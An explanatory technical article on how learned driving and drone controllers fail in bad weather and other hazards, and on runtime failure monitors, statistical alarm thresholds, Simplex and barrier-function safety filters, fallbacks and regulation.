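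Floods and ice could each do more harm per failure than either. Floods rank high for robotaxis because a Waymo car has already recognised the danger and driven on. Ice is the hardest hazard to rank, because the large fleets have driven too little in winter conditions for their crash records to support or contradict a high rank. Dark traffic lights have stalled far more robotaxis than any flood has, but so far the harm has been delay.

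This ranking is a judgement based on different kinds of evidence, and if any estimate of exposure is wrong by a factor of a few, neighbouring hazards could swap places. Ordinary rain could also belong higher, because it is so much more common than fog or floods that a small increase in risk per mile would add up to many crashes.

### Why a ranking for drones is weaker still

Learned flight controllers have no comparable public fleet record of hours flown, wind and weather encountered, or crashes. Published outdoor tests usually cover tens of flights. Even 100 flights without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of 3% per flight, which is far too high for anything that flies over people.

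The ranking for drones rests on failures in simulators and laboratories, on physics, and on accidents involving commercial drones that are not known to use end-to-end learned control. For policies that steer by camera, this evidence suggests the greatest hazard is obstacles that are outside the camera's view or too thin to show up in its images. Researchers identified the problem of obstacles outside the view from their own crashes, and delivery drones have repeatedly hit cables. For controllers that keep the aircraft steady without images, losing a rotor is the most serious single event, but strong wind is much more common.

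Aircraft size can reverse the ranking. In Huang's simulations, wind that often brought down a 27-gram drone had little effect on an 830-gram one. Falling from 10 metres, the small drone would land with less than 3 joules of energy and the larger one with about 80, so the drone that fails more often in wind can do less damage when it falls. Rain and ice on the propellers can't be ranked yet, because there are too few published flights of learned controllers in either to estimate a chance of failure.

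## Can a controller tell when it is failing, and what can take over?

Any hazard in that ranking would do less harm if a monitor detected the failure early enough for the system to choose a safe action and hand control to a backup before a crash. Tesla's software often missed the glare or warned the driver too late. Waymo's cars stopped and asked for help during the San Francisco power cut, but remote staff could not answer fast enough.

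### Disagreement among networks

A runtime monitor checks the controller during operation and can raise an alarm or trigger a backup. One common design compares the outputs of several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. The copies give similar outputs on images like those in training, because training penalises errors on those images. Nothing makes them agree on other images, so their outputs tend to diverge when the scene is unfamiliar.

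An early test of this idea in driving was *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020). Each network *k* in their group, or ensemble, estimates the likelihood *q*ₖ that an expert driver would follow plan *y* in scene *x*. The warning signal is the variance of the log-likelihoods:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

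Suppose three networks give a plan scores of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 on an ordinary street, a variance of about 0.007. At a roundabout, which was not in their training data, they might give scores of −1, −6 and −11, a variance of about 17. A car with only the first network would get a score of −1 and no sign of trouble.

Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the town did not have. They collected 50 crashes for each method and checked that method's warning signal four seconds before each crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, unlike the likelihood that a single network assigned to its own plan.

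They also used the scores to choose the plan, picking the one whose lowest score from any network was highest. This cautious planner completed 42% of the roundabout drives, compared with 20% for a similar planner that used a single network. It failed the rest because caution helps only if one of the candidate plans is good. Filos and colleagues therefore proposed asking a human driver for help whenever the variance passed a threshold, and learning from the answer. In their experiment the simulator's autopilot stood in for the human, so they did not test whether a distracted driver could respond.

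Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested a controller that responds in stages as its uncertainty grows. Each weight in the network has a range of likely values, so software can draw many slightly different versions of the network and count how many steer in nearly the same direction. If fewer than 70% agreed, the car slowed and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over. When the car approached a stationary vehicle in unfamiliar conditions, this raised the share of safe runs from 0% to about 90%, and in familiar conditions the car never stopped needlessly. But the team chose the thresholds after watching uncertainty rise as the car approached an obstacle in earlier simulated runs, so the results are probably optimistic.

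Copies of a network trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal studied a simulated light aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Five copies of its network confidently agreed on wrong answers from some starting positions, and disagreed from others where the aircraft was in no danger.

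### Reconstruction error and monitors that learn from crashes

Another type of monitor measures how unfamiliar the input is. It can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. If the autoencoder has trained only on normal driving, it rebuilds normal inputs well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm.

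A dangerous scene can look familiar. A car that cuts in too closely, for example, may look ordinary. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared a reconstruction monitor with one they had trained on simulated crashes. Their monitor reads the last quarter of a second of messages between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's modular driving software, and estimates whether a collision will follow within three seconds. They also tested a rule based on time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. They set each threshold to flag about 5% of safe moments, or frames.

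| Monitor | Dangerous frames flagged, motorway cut-ins | Dangerous frames flagged, junction | Junction collisions with an alarm | Median warning, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35% | 99 of 99 | 1.1 s |
| Reconstruction error | 11% | 23% | 82 of 99 | 3.7 s |
| EvoEye | 49% | 65% | 98 of 99 | 2.8 s |

On the motorway, EvoEye raised an alarm before all 25 collisions, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds. But only 37% of the motorway drives with an alarm ended in a collision, which means that it also raised an alarm in about 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely. With alarms in most drives, it would have raised one before most collisions even if the alarms were unrelated to danger. The earliest half of the warnings also came when the study's own labels still counted the situation as safe.

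Each drive contains hundreds of frames, so a low threshold per frame gives a high rate per drive. Requiring three alarmed frames in a row reduced the count only to about 39 of 50. Cheng and colleagues also built a search for simulated situations in which the monitor is wrong and retrained the monitor on them. This improved detection of previously missed dangers more than random sampling did.

Apollo is a modular system, so its monitor can read the messages between modules. An end-to-end network has no such messages, but planners such as UniAD keep separate internal vectors for nearby road users, the car's own intentions and the map. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small probe to these vectors. The probe gives each vector a risk score and combines the scores with an average that leans towards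 the highest, so that 50 harmless objects don't mask one dangerous car. It has at most 2,300 parameters and adds less than 3% to the planner's running time.

Liang and colleagues trained the probe on the planners' own failures in CARLA, including collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. They then tested it on 220 new routes without changing its thresholds. An alarm counted only if it came in the last two seconds before a failure. Across the three planners, the probe warned of 69% to 72% of failures, on average about 1.6 seconds ahead, and 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames triggered an alarm.

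With 1.6 seconds' warning, an automatic brake that reacted at once and slowed the car at 6 m/s² could stop it from about 70 km/h before it hit a stationary obstacle. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would reach the obstacle before braking.

Some collisions develop too fast for any of these alarms. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a conventional navigation controller in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with one alarm based on distance and another on signs of strain in the controller. Each alarm was allowed a 10% false-alarm rate. Braking could have prevented 309 collisions, but in 78 of them no alarm sounded until it was too late, typically by a twentieth of a second.

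### A guarantee and its limits

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets developers choose an alarm's detection rate in advance. For a failure alarm it works like this:

1. Collect *n* images that are known to lead to a failure and that the detector did not train on.
2. Let the detector give each image a risk score, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. To miss at most a share α of failures, set the threshold at the score in position *k*:

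$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 199 images and α = 5%, *k* is 190, so 190 of the images trigger the alarm. A new failure image is equally likely to land at any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it triggers the alarm is at least 190 in 200, or 95%. This guarantee holds for any detector, but a bad one needs a very low threshold and so raises many false alarms.

The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same conditions as the 199 calibration images. Chakraborty and colleagues set a target of catching 99.5% of failures, then tested the detector on evening images after training and calibrating it on morning and night ones. At Newark, a runway not used in training or calibration, it missed 1.9% of failures in clear weather, almost four times the 0.5% allowed by the target. At San Francisco it caught 99.9% of failures but classified only 72% of all images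 correctly, so almost all its errors there were false alarms.

Adding images from the new conditions to the calibration set restored the average to 99.5%, but developers must first collect examples of failure in those conditions. They can do this on a new runway in a simulator, though it would be much harder in a real dust storm.

### What 1% a minute does to a fleet

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the minutes it watches. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have 6,000 false alarms a day, or six per car. The chance of a 20-minute trip without one would be 0.99²⁰, about 82%, so almost one trip in five would include a needless warning or stop.

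If every alarm goes to a remote operator who needs three minutes to deal with it, ten new alarms a minute keep 30 operators busy all day. If the cars need help once in every 100,000 minutes, which is six times a day, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Operators who see so few real alarms will start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

One false alarm per car per month would require a rate about 180 times lower. A higher threshold easily achieves that, but it also delays or suppresses true alarms. Haze or low sun could trigger alarms in many cars at once, much as the dark traffic lights in San Francisco triggered a surge of requests.

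False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. If the car eases off the accelerator in response to a weak signal, hardly anybody notices a mistake, and the lower speed shortens the braking distance if the danger is real. The first step in Michelmore and colleagues' scheme works this way.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design gives a system a way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. As Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a high-performance controller drives, a simple backup stands by, and a decision unit switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the decision unit, so the main controller can be a network that nobody fully understands.

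The switch has to happen while the backup can still save the vehicle. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s, and its backup can only brake, at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car travels 4 metres during the delay and 33 while braking, so the decision unit must switch to the backup no later than 37 metres from the queue. If the engineers allow for a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the switching point moves out to 71 metres, and the backup will interrupt many approaches that the network would have handled well.

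Researchers have long complained about this over-caution. In *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) note that the classic mathematical approach proves safety only inside an ellipse-shaped set of states, which is usually much smaller than the set from which the system could recover. Their backup controller only has to keep the system safe, not finish the main controller's task, so it needs to step in less often.

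Abrupt switching also jolts the passengers by suddenly changing the steering or speed. Ramakrishna and colleagues instead blended the commands of an end-to-end steering network and a conventional lane-following program on a small remote-controlled car, using reinforcement learning to set the proportions. The car left its track 60% less often than with the network alone, and drove faster. But this approach replaces the verified switch that made Simplex attractive with a learned mixing rule, and averaging a swerve to the left with one to the right can again steer the car straight into the obstacle.

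### Barrier functions: a limit on every command

A control barrier function does not wait for an alarm. It checks every command and changes it as little as necessary. Engineers define a margin *h* that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and allow only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

The dot means rate of change, and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never gets there. For a car that must stay 5 metres from an obstacle at distance *d*, the margin is *h* = *d* − 5 and it shrinks at the car's speed *v*. With α = 0.25 per second, the rule becomes a speed limit:

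$$v\le 0.25\,(d-5)$$

The car may drive at up to 20 m/s when the obstacle is 85 metres away, 10 m/s when it is 45 metres away and 2 m/s when it is 13 metres away. To stay within this limit, the car must brake at 5 m/s² at first and less hard later, which is possible on dry tarmac but not on ice. The safety-shielded drone in the forest tests used a version of the same rule that limits acceleration instead of speed.

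### When the backup is blind too

The distance *d* in that speed limit comes from the sensors. If fog hides a stopped truck from them, the software calculates a very large margin and the filter lets the car continue at any speed. Simplex has the same weakness, because its decision unit compares a measured distance with the 37 metres the backup needs. The mathematical proof is still correct, but it covers only obstacles the sensors detect.

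If the sensor is merely inaccurate, engineers can subtract the largest possible error *e* from the measured distance:

$$v\le 0.25\,(d_{\text{measured}}-e-5)$$

If a reading of 85 metres could be off by up to 10, the filter allows 17.5 m/s instead of 20. This approach is harder to apply when the vehicle can steer as well as brake. If the filter requires a command that is safe for every position the vehicle might be in, the vehicle can freeze in front of an obstacle, because some of those positions require a swerve to the left and others a swerve to the right.

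Rober, Jia and How (2026) present a safety filter in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The filter assumes the worst case for how the safety margin would change by itself, but uses the single best estimate to predict a command's effect, so it can still commit to passing an obstacle on one side. They then trained a small network to copy the filter's safety allowance, and trained it further to shrink the allowance wherever simulated runs showed it was larger than needed.

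The filters were tested on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each setting. At the larger of the two published error levels, the drone hit the obstacle or broke another safety limit in 17.7% of flights with an ordinary barrier function. Neither new filter had any such failures, and the learned one added less than a tenth of a second to the flight. An older method that guards against every possible position was also safe, but it took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for the learned filter, and 2% of its flights ran out of time.

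In tests on a real four-legged robot, the ordinary filter allowed three collisions in ten runs and the learned filter allowed none. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and its position estimate was also deliberately shifted by 15 centimetres. If the two filters were equally good, a gap like that would still occur by chance about one time in five, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

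These methods need a known limit on the error. Rober and colleagues also gave the software the obstacles' positions and made only the robot's own position uncertain. That setup resembles satellite positioning drift on a drone, but not a blinded camera, because no sensible value of *e* covers a truck the camera fails to detect.

A safer approach is to assume that an obstacle stands just beyond the distance at which the sensor is certain to detect one. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this to air taxis. Its Simplex design runs a simple lidar program, whose limits engineers can calculate, alongside the neural networks that detect objects. Within a certain range, any obstacle of a given size will return at least two neighbouring laser points. If the program finds something in the landing path that the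 networks missed, it overrides them, and the aircraft stops and hovers. The aircraft must be able to stop within the detection range, which limits its speed. With a range of 50 metres, a computing delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4.69 m/s², it may descend at 21 m/s. If fog cuts the range to a quarter, the limit falls to about 10 m/s. The aircraft therefore slows before any obstacle appears, provided that the software has an accurate estimate of the reduced range.

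Bansal and colleagues also let the flight controller estimate in real time how hard it can brake, instead of always assuming heavy wind, a full load and two failed engines. In simulation, this shortened an unobstructed landing from 100 metres by 34%, and the aircraft never hit anything. A sudden gust can still lower the descent speed limit below the aircraft's current speed. The test included no neural detector, because the team assumed that the networks had missed every obstacle. The guarantee excludes glass and very dark surfaces.

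### Mapping the failures beforehand

Chakraborty and colleagues approached the blinded camera from the other end, by working out in advance which situations defeat the controller. Reachability analysis finds every starting position from which the vehicle will end up somewhere unsafe. For the taxiing aircraft, the value of a starting position *x* is

$$V(x)=\min_{0\le t\le T}\; l\big(\text{position at time }t\big)$$

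where *l* is the distance to the edge of the runway, negative beyond it. If *V* is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway within the time *T*, here ten seconds. The team obtained about a million images from a flight simulator, recorded how the controller steered in each, and trained a network to approximate *V*. This took about 15 hours, against an estimated 70 days for simulating a full drive from every point.

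The map showed that the controller sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and followed it off the tarmac. This happened in the morning but not at night, when the marking was too dark to see. The map also showed why the size of an error in the network's position estimate is a poor guide to danger. Depending on where the aircraft was, it could recover from a large error or leave the runway because a small one grew.

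The team used the map to label images as safe or unsafe, then trained the failure detector on them. Each alarm triggered a fallback that cut the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s, and repeated alarms could bring it to a halt. The share of starting conditions that ended in failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, so more than half of the failures remained. One reason may be that the fallback slows the aircraft so gradually. Even if the detector raised an alarm on all 25 images it processes each second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from its taxiing speed of 5 m/s.

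In another version, an alarm made the aircraft steer by a noisy position signal such as GPS instead of the camera, which also shrank the set of failures considerably. This fallback helps when glare blinds the camera, because glare does not affect GPS.

### Who or what takes over

| Fallback | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | The alert, and the driver's attention and eyesight | Needs several seconds, and the same fog or sun may blind the driver |
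| Stop at the roadside | Enough sensing and steering to change lanes | There may be no hard shoulder |
| Remote staff | The data link, the cameras and a free operator | Queues when many vehicles ask at once |
| Emergency landing | Motors, a height estimate and clear ground below | Wind, battery and people underneath |

A human driver is the most capable replacement for a failing controller, but the slowest to take over. At motorway speed, a driver needs about five seconds' warning to stop in time, while an automatic brake needs about half that. EvoEye's median motorway warning of 4.2 seconds would therefore be enough only for the brake.

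Pulling over is better than stopping in the lane, but it takes longer. A car that slows gently from 25 m/s at 2 m/s² travels 156 metres before it stops, and on the way it must find a gap in the traffic and a clear place to stop. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, it can see only the first third of that distance when it starts to brake. A car that has lost its cameras completely has little choice but to brake in its lane with the hazard lights on and rely on the drivers behind to avoid it.

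Remote staff are suited to problems that can wait. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the air taxi reaches a safe hover before asking a person for help. A car can wait at the kerb for an hour, but one that stops in a junction can block traffic, as the San Francisco stalls showed. A hovering aircraft can wait only as long as its battery lasts, so it must also be able to land without help. Descending from 50 metres at 2 m/s takes 25 seconds, during which the aircraft must stay upright, measure its height and avoid obstacles below. A simple backup controller can do this in calm air, but in a strong gust or after the loss of a rotor, it is limited by the same shortage of thrust that made the main controller fail.

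Every fallback also depends on how far ahead the monitor predicts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested different numbers of steps. The monitor reacted too late when it predicted only one or two steps ahead. The share of sound plans it rejected rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell back to 2% at eight. The preferred setting was four steps, but this may not hold elsewhere, because the success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs per setting.

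### What regulators ask for

The most specific international rule for road vehicles is UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver stays available. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must stop the car, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request and braking no harder than 4 m/s², though it may act at once after a severe failure. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for weather that shortens the sensors' range, such as slowing down or refusing to switch on.

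The ten seconds protect the driver from a sudden handover, but at 130 km/h, the highest speed that later amendments allow, the car covers 360 metres in that time. A controller that has just signalled that it cannot cope must drive well over that distance, or a second system must do so. A camera-only car would struggle to do this in sudden glare.

Regulation 157 does not distinguish between learned and hand-written software. Neither does a wider UN text on automated driving, which a working party approved in January 2026. The wider text relies on the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe, audits of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. That argument is harder to make for an end-to-end network than for a modular system, because the network's developers cannot show that each part works as intended.

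Aviation regulators have so far addressed machine learning mostly in systems that work alongside people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for software that assists a human or shares a task with one. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, and monitor in flight whether the aircraft has left those conditions. It left fully autonomous functions for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal rule proposal for trustworthy AI.

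In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and prefers to gain experience with low-risk applications first. The roadmap does not include a test for learned flight controllers to pass.

Simplex designs appeal to aircraft engineers partly because the safety argument can rest on a simple, verified backup controller and the switch to it. Bansal and colleagues argue that deep networks do not yet allow the complete analysis that certification of safety-critical software requires. Developers of a Simplex design must still prove that the backup's own sensors will work in the conditions that made the network fail.
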